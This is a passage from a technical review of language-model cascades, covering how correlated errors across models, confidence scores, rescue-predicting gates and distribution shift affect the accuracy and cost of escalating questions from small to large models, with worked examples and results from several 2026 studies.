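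Goel and colleagues studied 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even within individual subjects. Part of this increase could reflect greater certainty, which raises CAPA scores, but the researchers found consistent trends with other measures. The models' answers came from the same HuggingFace leaderboard as Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent. The trend on HELM is more independent evidence.

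Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

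The random baselines probably overstate how much of this overlap comes from the models, because they assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of wrong answers, two unrelated models will match on 54% of their joint errors, not far below HELM's 60%. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such preferences across 189 models and 31,554 questions. A statistical model that used the option each language model chose predicted unseen answers better than one that used only whether the answer was right. Mistakes caused by a tempting option are still shared, but replacing one of the models may not prevent them.

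### Estimation questions

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided the problem of tempting answer options by using questions with numerical answers. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10 million for a true value of 1 million has an error of +1.

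One study averaged each model's errors on each question, then correlated these averages between models. The mean correlation across the 105 pairs of models was 0.827, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. Three checks that limited their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 remained after removing this shared trend. Two other question sets also gave correlations below 0.827, with 0.69 on science competition questions and 0.41 on a set of only 15 guessing questions.

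Models from the same family were about as alike as models from different families, with correlations of 0.833 and 0.825. Pairs from the same generation correlated more strongly than pairs from different generations (0.871 against 0.824), but Fortuna and Bertalanič treat this result as exploratory. Kim and colleagues found a clear effect of sharing a company, but they had far more models and measured whether models chose the same wrong option, rather than the size and direction of their errors. With the 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, an effect of a few points would be hard to detect.

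The study also helps explain why repeated sampling can miss errors. A model's answers to the same question tended to be wrong in the same way, and this shared error accounted for a median of 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, and letting the models discuss their answers left the shared error almost unchanged. Teams that combined five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that used only one of the models, but they were not detectably better than a team that used only the best model.

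These results apply to open models with extended reasoning switched off. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test frontier models, which may make fewer of the arithmetic and decomposition errors that estimation questions tend to cause.

### Possible causes

Wrong answer keys can make accurate models look more alike even if their real mistakes are independent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that each know 90% of the true answers will both give the true answer to about 16 of those 20, and these will be scored as matching mistakes. They will both be wrong on only about 10 of the other 980 questions. Their matching rate is therefore 0.68, compared with 0.34 for two models that each know half of the answers. Kim and colleagues' regressions don't adjust for this, so wrong keys could account for some of their accuracy trend.

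Wrong answer keys are unlikely to be the main reason the models' errors were correlated on the estimation questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged questions where the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They found 29 of 529, and removing them lowered the typical average error only from 1.41 to 1.34 powers of ten. Four of the flagged questions had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. The audit can miss wrong keys on questions where the models' estimates are spread out.

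Intrinsically hard questions lead models to fail together even when the models have no shared history. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists computationally hard problems as a source of error. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, none of five model runs answered 244 of the 423 questions correctly, while exactly one run solved 49 others. Difficulty doesn't explain why wrong answers match, however, unless the question also has a tempting wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not drive their accuracy trend.

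A test's format can also make models appear to share gaps in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill and difficulty would predict. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, largely because Llama 3.2 1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remaining pattern was marginal, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related releases. The analysis could easily have missed weaker patterns and considered only whether answers were right, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models' wrong answers match.

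**Overlapping training data** is a plausible cause of shared mistakes because models reproduce factual errors in the text they learn from, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) attributes shared mistakes about writing systems to this overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, from four different developers, were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes/no questions, though wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. About 44% of the shared errors were on whether a script was used for religion, where the models may have applied a looser definition than Fukui's database. Fukui did not compare models trained on different text, so the result is consistent with shared data as the cause but doesn't establish it.

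**Distillation from the same teacher** is even harder to identify as a cause of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture make more similar mistakes. This is evidence that related models err alike, since many models on the HuggingFace leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. But those models inherit weights, whereas a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without sharing its architecture or developer. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit the influence of distillation, and still found that mistakes became more similar with accuracy. However, some of those models could have been distilled from another developer's model. Neither group trained otherwise identical models with different teachers or different data, which could separate the effects of shared teachers and shared data.

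## What shared mistakes do to the value of escalation

An escalation is worthwhile only if it rescues a wrong answer. It does harm if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and it leaves accuracy unchanged if both models are right or both are wrong. A cascade's accuracy is therefore the small model's accuracy, plus the share of questions rescued, minus the share harmed.

In the earlier example, the small model was right 80% of the time, and the gate escalated 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. The large model was wrong on 10% of questions, whether or not the small model had got them right. Suppose instead that it is wrong on 35% of the questions the small model misses and on 3.75% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 10%, and out of 1,000 questions the gate still escalates 240:

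| Small model | Large model | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right (rescue) | 108 | 78 |
| right | wrong (harm) | 12 | 4.5 |
| right | right | 108 | 115.5 |
| wrong | wrong | 12 | 42 |

The cascade's error rate rises from 10.4% to 12.65%, so the operator would now do clearly better by sending everything to the large model. Both models are as accurate as before, the score identifies the small model's errors equally well, and the cost is the same. To match the large model, the gate would have to catch 80% of the small model's errors instead of 62%. Even a perfect gate, which escalated only the questions that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right, would leave 7% of answers wrong instead of 2%. In Zellinger and Thomson's covariance formula, the large model's term, which they treat as negligible, now adds 2.25 points to the error rate, while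 the small model's term subtracts 7.2.

Some measures of wasted escalation don't capture this loss. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tracks the share of escalations that replace a right answer with a wrong one ("harmful") and the share where the small model was already right ("wasted"). In the example, shared errors lower the harmful share from 5% to 1.9% and leave the wasted share at 50%, so the worse cascade looks slightly better. The problem shows up in the share where both models are wrong, which rises from 5% to 17.5%. All of these shares require graded answers from both models, so an operator can compute them on a labelled sample but not on live questions.

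Burleigh tests for the problem more directly by checking two conditions. The small model must do worse on the questions it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated questions. An AUROC for the small model's answers measures only how well the cascade meets the first condition.

### Scores that rank both models' errors

The example still assumes that the gate is equally likely to escalate a small-model error whether or not the large model can fix it, but a real gate may do worse. If the 120 wrong answers it escalates include all 70 questions that both models miss, the large model corrects only 50 of the 120 and the cascade's error rate is 15.45%. This can happen when the small model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model.

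Bouchard derives a formula for this effect. Sort the questions by the small model's confidence, escalate the lowest fraction t, and compare the cascade's accuracy with that from escalating a random fraction t. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the gain from using the score is

G = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models over all questions. AUROC₁ is the usual AUROC of the small model's score for its own answers. AUROC₂ uses the same score but measures how well it separates the large model's right answers from its wrong ones.

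To prove the formula, let ρ be a question's position in the confidence ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The gate escalates the question when t is greater than ρ, which happens at a share 1 − ρ of all escalation rates. Random escalation reaches it half the time on average. Relative to random escalation, the question therefore contributes (½ − ρ) times the change in correctness from escalating it, which is 1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Averaging over questions gives the covariance of ρ with the small model's correctness minus its covariance with the large model's correctness. Each covariance equals the corresponding term in the formula if no scores are tied.

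With the accuracies from the example, 80% and 90%, and an AUROC₁ of 0.8, the first term is 4.8 points. If the confidence score contains no information about the large model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the cascade gains the full 4.8 points. The gain falls to 3.0 points if AUROC₂ is 0.7, and to about 1.7 if it is 0.85. An operator who looked only at AUROC₁ would see 0.8 in all three cases.

The gain can also be negative. The weight a(1 − a) is largest for a model that is right half the time, so the large model's term carries more weight when the small model is almost always wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Bouchard's cheapest model was right 4.4% of the time and the most accurate 38.2%. If a score had an AUROC of 0.8 for both models, escalating by that score would be 5.8 points worse on average than escalating at random, because the lowest scores would go to questions that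 neither model could answer.

The confidence scores that Bouchard took from real models varied widely in how well they predicted the second model's correctness as well as the first's. In the two-model cascades selected for TriviaQA, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.745 for the first model's answers and 0.650 for the second's, and it gained 2.6 points over random escalation. On competition mathematics, a score from a classifier trained to predict the first model's correctness had a similar AUROC for the first model, 0.748, but 0.726 for the second, and it gained only 0.3 points. The models' accuracies also affect these figures, but all seven confidence scores Bouchard tested gained less than 0.4 points on mathematics.

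### Why a third model rarely helps

If one escalation saves money, a longer chain might save more. Chen and colleagues used three-model chains in *FrugalGPT*, but Bouchard points out that they did not compare them with well-tuned pairs. Bouchard made that comparison at 500 budgets between the cost of the cheapest model and that of the most accurate one. For each budget, Bouchard searched exhaustively on half of the questions for the best models and thresholds, with a limit of one to five models, and tested the result on the other half. The experiment covered 50 random splits of each benchmark and nine scores.

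Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the budget by the 2.1 to 8.2 points reported earlier. Part of that gain has little to do with the confidence score, because a single model often leaves much of the budget unspent and a cascade can spend the remainder on escalations. With average token entropy as the score, two-model cascades spent more than single models by an average of 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Even random escalation would gain some accuracy from that extra spending.

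Allowing more than two models in a chain barely improved accuracy. Bouchard compared limits of three, four and five models with a limit of two for each score and benchmark. In 118 of the 135 comparisons, the longer limit did not improve average test accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The search often chose longer chains because they fitted the tuning questions better, but most of that advantage disappeared on the test questions. Overfitting was only part of the reason, because even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, where overfitting could not hurt, a third model never added more than 0.9 points at any budget.

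To see whether better scores would change this, Bouchard replaced the real scores with simulated ones and kept the models' actual answers and costs. When the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended on whether their own model was right, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then mixed in a measure of shared difficulty, the fraction of the other seven models that got the question wrong, and readjusted the scores to keep their AUROC for their own model at 0.9. Each cell below shows the value for scores with no added difficulty on the left and with as much as the target AUROC allowed on the right.

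| Benchmark | AUROC for the later models' answer | Gain over random escalation (points) | Gain from allowing a third model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | +0.81 → −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | +1.07 → −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | +0.44 → −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | +0.57 → −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

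Wherever adding a third model had improved results, the gain disappeared. On three benchmarks, escalating based on the scores became worse on average than escalating at random, although the scores were as good as before by the usual measure. Two-model cascades still beat single models, but by a smaller margin.

Shared difficulty also weakens the second gate. Questions reach the second model only if the first model's score is low, so if both scores reflect difficulty, the second model gets mostly hard questions and its scores vary less. On MMLU, the second model's AUROC on the questions that reached it fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

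Bouchard simulated the scores in only one way and drew them only once for the difficulty experiment. Adding difficulty also made the models' scores more alike, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting the later models' errors from the effect of having several scores with the same information. Without added difficulty, the gain over random escalation was large on LiveCodeBench, but a third model didn't help there either. The formula describes one gate with everything after it held fixed, so it can't predict whether a longer chain will be worthwhile.

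### Judges that repeat each other's confident errors

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether models built in different ways make different mistakes when grading work against a rubric. The cheap judges were two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The expensive judges were three language models from their vendors' faster, cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 combinations of a submission and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

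Rao and Callison-Burch split the material into nine panels, seven of which mostly used graded scales. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven, 84 in total, and checked the three language models' verdicts on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that same answer to other submissions with the same criterion and human rating. The comparison needs this baseline because most of the judges graded more harshly than the human raters, and shared harshness alone would often make them agree. For the Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

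Lowering the rate of confident errors would therefore have done little for a cascade that started with Jev, because the language models would have corrected very few of the 84 errors even if the gate had escalated them all. The 84 errors are a small sample, but across the full set of Jev's errors, the language models also repeated wrong answers more often than the baseline on every graded panel. The repeats were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which a gate keeps.

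Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable judgements. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state, in which case every judge would miss them for the same reason. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these explanations from the effects of shared training data, and the Decider's training data include some labels that an OpenAI model generated. If the human ratings are at fault, the judges are more accurate than they appear, but the language models still add little to Jev's verdicts.

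A cascade can be more accurate than its large model only by keeping correct answers from the small model on questions the large model would have got wrong. In the example, there are 68 such answers per 1,000 questions when the errors are independent and 25.5 when they are shared. Rao and Callison-Burch found at most 14 in the best Jev cascade for each graded panel.

Each cascade was replayed on the recorded verdicts and compared with the most accurate single judge, counting the decision model as one of the judges. With thresholds chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half, the best Jev cascade gained 1.5 points, and the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. The largest gain in any condition with the cheaper language models was 2.7 points, with a threshold chosen on the test data. With each vendor's higher-priced model as the second stage, the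 gain over the best judge from either tier was at most 1.7 points.

On seven of the nine panels, a Jev cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost. When the language models read the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper than judging one criterion at a time, this held on only four panels. On ELLIPSE, a set of learner essays, the matching cascade cost 99.8% as much as the language model because Jev's confidence did not separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.49).

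Cascades that started with the Decider gained little for another reason. On six panels, the Decider was already the most accurate single judge when asked with one of its question formats. On ELLIPSE, its cascade was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model it escalated to, but the Decider alone would have done better still.

Escalation can still improve accuracy in some cases despite shared mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models on detecting five kinds of unsupported or contradictory content in 9,852 items. For each kind, they built a cascade from the three most accurate models, starting with the best, so uncertain items went to models that were weaker overall. On three of the five kinds, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on flawed items and on clean items) by 1.9 to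 3.3 points over the best single model. The cascades matched or beat the language model gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost.

The gains are optimistic, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 36 combinations of escalation rates on the same items they used for evaluation. But a weaker second model can still help if it is better on the items the first model is unsure about, and judges with similar accuracy can make quite different errors. When checking whether claims matched a source text, the Decider and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but the Decider missed 31.5% of the flawed items and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. An operator should measure how two judges' errors overlap, because their accuracies and designs are a poor guide to it.

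### Predicting rescues instead of errors

One response to shared mistakes is to change what the gate predicts. Most trained gates still predict whether the small model is wrong. For example, *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) trains a small classifier on whether the cheaper model's answers were correct, and escalates when the estimated chance of a correct answer is below 0.5. This is the right target if the large model never makes mistakes. Otherwise, the system also pays to escalate questions that both models get wrong.

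In the example with shared errors, the small model is wrong on 200 questions, and the large model can fix 130 of them. Suppose the operator can escalate only 130 questions. A gate that identifies the small model's errors perfectly, but not which ones the large model can fix, yields about 85 corrected answers. A gate that identifies the fixable errors perfectly yields all 130. With 200 escalations, the first gate would reach the same accuracy, so predicting which errors are fixable helps most when the escalation budget is tight.

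Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, prove the general rule. A gate that may escalate k questions maximises expected accuracy by choosing those for which the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm is highest. This holds because swapping a chosen question for one with a higher difference can only raise expected accuracy. They estimate the two probabilities with two small neural networks, trained on questions that both models have answered. Once trained, the networks need only the small model's answer probabilities and a few basic features, such as the length of the prompt.

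The experiment used 5,165 multiple-choice questions, half for training and half for testing, with Qwen3-4B as the small model (61.8% accurate) and Qwen3-8B as the large one (68.9%). The table gives the cascade's accuracy when the gate escalates a quarter or half of the questions.

| What the gate uses to rank questions | 25% escalated | 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (random escalation) | 63.5% | 65.4% |
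| the small model's confidence | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| predicted error of the small model | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| predicted rescue | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| predicted rescue minus predicted harm | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Changing the target from errors to rescues minus harms, with the same inputs, added 1.5 and 1.3 points. When Wang, Li and colleagues left one of the three benchmarks out of training and tested on it, the advantage shrank to between 0.5 and 1.1 points. A 1.3-point difference is about 34 of the roughly 2,600 test questions.

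Other figures in the paper contradict each other. It reports that 12.4% of the test questions would end in a rescue, but also that 69% of the calls were rescues when the gate escalated a quarter of the questions, which would be 17% of all questions. A perfect gate should also reach its maximum accuracy, 74.2%, once it has escalated 12.4% of the questions, but the paper reports only 71.1% for it at 25%. These contradictions don't affect the proof, but they make the size of the measured gains doubtful.

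The gains may not justify the running time for this pair of models either. Qwen3-4B took 12.8 milliseconds per question and Qwen3-8B took 19.6. At 50% escalation, the cascade averages 22.6 milliseconds, 15% longer than running Qwen3-8B on every question, and gains half a point of accuracy. At 25%, it averages 17.7 milliseconds, which saves 10% of the time but loses 1.3 points. A cascade needs a larger difference in running time between its models to be useful, whatever its gate predicts.

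Bouchard's experiments test the same idea more broadly. Two of the nine scores came from regressions trained on the same target, the next model's correctness minus the current model's. One regression used the five token-probability scores as inputs, and the other used embeddings (numerical representations) of the question and answer. Bouchard also trained scores on the same inputs to predict only the current model's correctness.

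With token-probability inputs, switching to the new target changed the gain of two-model cascades over the best single model by between −0.01 and +0.58 points. With embeddings, the switch made almost no difference on MMLU but added 1.3 to 2.7 points on the other four benchmarks. Much of that improvement came from a weak starting point, since the embedding score trained on correctness was the weakest of the nine on three of those benchmarks and tied for the weakest on TriviaQA. The embedding score with the new target beat the best untrained token-probability score on each benchmark by 0.2 to 0.7 points in three cases, but was worse by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 1.6 on MMLU. With this score, allowing a third model lowered test accuracy on all five benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points.

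A likely reason for the mixed results is that the small model's output contains little information about what the large model knows. Bouchard measured how well each score separated the questions that would end in a rescue from the rest. On mathematics, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench, the average AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.60 for all nine scores, including those trained for this purpose. Better training targets can't add the missing information, but richer inputs might.

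Predicting rescues also requires more data. Bouchard could train one correctness predictor per model, but needed a separate benefit predictor for each pair of models a cascade might use, or 28 for the pool of eight. If an operator replaces the large model, a correctness predictor for the small model still applies, but a rescue predictor must be retrained on the new model's answers.

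## Thresholds when the questions change

An operator tunes a threshold on a sample of questions with known answers, so the measured error rate holds only while later questions resemble the sample. The questions can change even if the model, its prompt and the scoring formula stay the same. Researchers call such a change distribution shift.

Sometimes only the mix of questions changes, as when a product attracts more hard questions but the gate treats easy and hard ones as before. In other cases the relation between scores and correctness changes, so that answers scored 0.9 are right less often than they were in the sample. The two kinds of shift affect the escalation rate differently.

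### More hard questions in the mix

Suppose that a gate keeps 90% of the answers to easy questions, of which 2% are wrong, and 40% of the answers to hard questions, of which 35% are wrong. The operator tuned it when a fifth of the questions were hard, and now half are. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | 20% hard | 50% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: answers kept (wrong) | 720 (14.4) | 450 (9) |
| Hard questions: answers kept (wrong) | 80 (28) | 200 (70) |
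| Error rate among kept answers | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| Questions escalated | 200 | 350 |

The error rate among kept answers more than doubles, and the operator pays for 75% more escalations. A fixed escalation rate would avoid the extra cost but probably raise the error rate further, because the gate would have to accept another 150 answers with lower scores to keep 800 as before.

The mix of questions reaching the large model changes too. Hard questions make up 60% of the escalated questions at first and 86% later, so a threshold on the large model's own answers would also apply to a new mix. Even when incoming traffic stays the same, a later gate receives only the questions that earlier gates escalate. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) tunes a threshold for each model so that that model's set of plausible answers includes the right one with probability at least 1 − α, and keeps an answer when the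 set contains only one. For a chain of K models, the worst-case guarantee is only 1 − Kα. With three models and an α of 10%, that is 70%, compared with 90% for a single model.

The mix matters this much only because the same score corresponds to different accuracy on easy and hard questions. If the scores were calibrated within each group, at most 20% of the answers kept by a gate at 0.8 would be wrong in either group, whatever the mix. Since 35% of the kept hard answers are wrong, the scores on hard questions must be too high. This can go unnoticed in the tuning sample because only a tenth of its kept answers come from hard questions.

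In an extreme case, a score can distinguish between categories of questions but not between questions in the same category. *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026) reports that the estimate behind a routing decision had a correlation of 0.792 with its target overall but about zero within every category. If most traffic came from one category, a gate using that estimate would do no better than escalating questions at random.

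Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how often a threshold exceeds its error limit when the mix of questions changes. For three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they tuned thresholds to limit errors to 10% of kept answers. They tuned on half of ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, and tested on the other half, repeating this over 500 random splits. When they changed the proportions of easy, medium and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own scores, which ties the groups to the threshold, but the limit was still broken when they used another model's scores instead.

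Separate thresholds for each difficulty level protect against this, because if every group stays within 10%, any mix of the groups does too. On the original mix, however, they cut the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48%, while lowering its error rate among kept answers from 7.0% to 1.8%. They also require the system to identify each new question's difficulty level.

### Scores that change their meaning

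A rising escalation rate gives the operator some warning when the mix of questions gets harder, but there may be no warning when a given score no longer means the same chance of being right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models judge which of two responses people would prefer, and the judge declined to answer when its score was too uncertain. Under their tuning rule for a 10% error limit, each wrong verdict kept adds 0.9 to a total, each right one subtracts 0.1, and the total must end at −1 or lower. Ten right verdicts satisfy the rule if there are no errors, but one error raises the number needed to nineteen.

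They then moved thresholds between three sets of human preferences. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Threshold tuned on | Used on | Verdicts kept | Wrong among kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 59.0% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 59.6% | 15.7% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 63.1% | 14.9% |
| MT-Bench | MT-Bench | 24.8% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 35.0% | 4.9% |

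RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks. Its threshold kept almost the same share of verdicts on MT-Bench as on RewardBench, but the error rate rose by 60%. An operator monitoring only the escalation rate would have missed that increase. Across all the judges, the error rate reached 20% when the threshold came from RewardBench. A threshold from MT-Bench was too strict for RewardBench. The error rate stayed well within the limit, but the threshold kept only 35% of verdicts, compared with 59% for RewardBench's own threshold.

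This excess caution can make a gate useless. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) moved thresholds between security datasets, with a 5% limit on risk. The limit held in all eight configurations, but a threshold tuned on a two-class dataset deferred 95.7% of cases in a three-class dataset. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that quality metrics look fine during this kind of failure, and only an audit of costs or traffic shares reveals it.

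Some thresholds do transfer. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds tuned on LongFact, a set of long factual texts, kept errors broadly in line with their targets on FactScore, another such set, though less closely than on LongFact.

Routers that choose a model from the question alone appear more fragile, because they have no answer score that might show a question is unfamiliar. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested two earlier routers on three tasks missing from their training. The routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, against 64.5% for always using the largest model, and on one task both did worse than the smallest model. The paper's own router reached 66.1%. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, with cost ignored, none of the routers it tested beat the best single model on questions unlike those in training.

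### Degraded inputs

Questions can also keep their subject and difficulty but arrive in worse condition, for example as bad scans or blurred photographs. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied this in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, using a cascade of a small image classifier and a larger one. They trained both on clean pictures, fixed the threshold at 0.7, and then added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to the test pictures. They say the gate can fail by accepting degraded pictures that it should escalate, or by escalating so many that the cascade no longer saves anything.

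On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, noise cut the cascade's accuracy from 92.2% to between 38% and 58%, depending on severity. The large model was still right on 84% of images under the mildest noise, so it could have corrected many of the small model's mistakes. But the scores had become much worse at identifying those mistakes. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gate achieved about 0.35 of the possible gain over random escalation under noise, compared with 0.686 on clean images. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so a new threshold alone would not have repaired the gate.

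Mitra and colleagues estimate that the cascade lost about 19 points of recoverable accuracy, but the size of that loss is doubtful because their figures are hard to reconcile. Under the mildest noise, they report 67% accuracy for the small model and 58% for the cascade, which is possible only if the large model did worse than the small one on the escalated images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, severe noise pushed both models below 10%, so no gate could have helped.

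They also tested sequences of 30 frames in which the picture changed gradually. On the ten-class set, accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, while the escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The gate sent fewer pictures to the large model just as the small one got worse. Predictions also changed less from frame to frame, which an operator could mistake for robustness. Every change in escalation they report was a decrease, so they did not measure the excessive escalation they warn about.

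Degraded input doesn't always break a gate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a model 6 frames of each video instead of 18 and kept the same threshold. The share of questions it answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, as it should with weaker evidence, and the error rate among its answers barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. The second error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from about 15 mistakes in 161 answers. The threshold may have kept working here because the remaining frames were still clean, whereas noise produced pictures unlike any in the classifiers' training data.

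### How RouteNLP held up

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, tested a language model cascade on shifted benchmarks and in a company. Their tests covered finance, customer service and legal work. A router assigns each query to one of four models, from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4-Turbo, and the system escalates the query if the answer's average token uncertainty is too high. They used 500 labelled examples to set a separate cutoff for each task and model, aiming to keep confident errors to at most 5% of queries.

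| Traffic | Confident errors | Cost (always GPT-4-Turbo = 1) | Quality (always GPT-4-Turbo = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 4.2% | 0.159 | 0.971 |
| Different mix of tasks | 5.4% | 0.192 | 0.967 |
| Harder queries | 6.8% | 0.214 | 0.963 |
| Domain shift of 20% | 8.1% | 0.248 | 0.958 |

Errors and costs rose together, as in the example with more hard questions. Average quality fell by only 1.3 points in the worst case, while the rate of confident errors nearly doubled, so average quality is a poor warning sign.

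With 500 examples, the measured rate on familiar traffic was 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 6.6%. This was enough to show that the rate was not far above the 5% target, but not that it was below it. The interval was 2.7% to 5.5% with 1,000 examples, which still includes the target, and 3.4% to 14.4% with 100. Guo and colleagues give no intervals for the shifted traffic. If those figures rest on samples of similar size, the domain shift made a detectable difference but the change in the task mix did not.

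The way they set the cutoff also doesn't support the guarantee they claim. They use only the right answers, placing the cutoff so that about 95% of them fall on the confident side. This limits how many right answers the gate escalates, but not how many wrong answers it accepts. If a model got 100 of the 500 examples wrong and half of those errors fell on the confident side, confident errors would make up 10% of all queries. The 4.2% was measured on these tasks, and the procedure would not ensure it on others.

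The company pilot ran for eight weeks in customer service, at about 5,000 queries a day. Live queries were harder than the benchmark's, and the most expensive model handled 9.7% of them instead of the predicted 7.3%. Confident errors were 4.8%. Guo and colleagues recalibrated every week, so the pilot can't show how long a threshold would have lasted without recalibration. Two kinds of input that the benchmark lacked, garbled text from scanned documents and references to earlier turns of a conversation, mostly added cost because the system escalated them. Two experts judged 2.6% of 500 sampled responses unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before the pilot, a difference of four responses.

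*CascadeRec* (2026) reports a more basic problem with a deployed recommendation system. Users with short histories were expected to benefit most from a computationally intensive language model, but in tests on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the users with the longest histories benefited. On Amazon data, the planned rule would have applied the model to users whose recommendations it made worse.

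### Thresholds from very few examples

A threshold set on a small sample can be wrong even before the traffic changes. If a gate keeps 15 answers in the sample and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is at most 5% at the same confidence takes 59 kept answers with no errors.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) set thresholds from 15 examples per dataset for models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. The score was semantic entropy over five sampled answers, and each threshold was the average entropy of the examples the model got right. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered about 20% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, so its threshold there was probably the average of about three examples. Llama 3.2 1B got no WinoGrande questions right, which would leave no examples to average.

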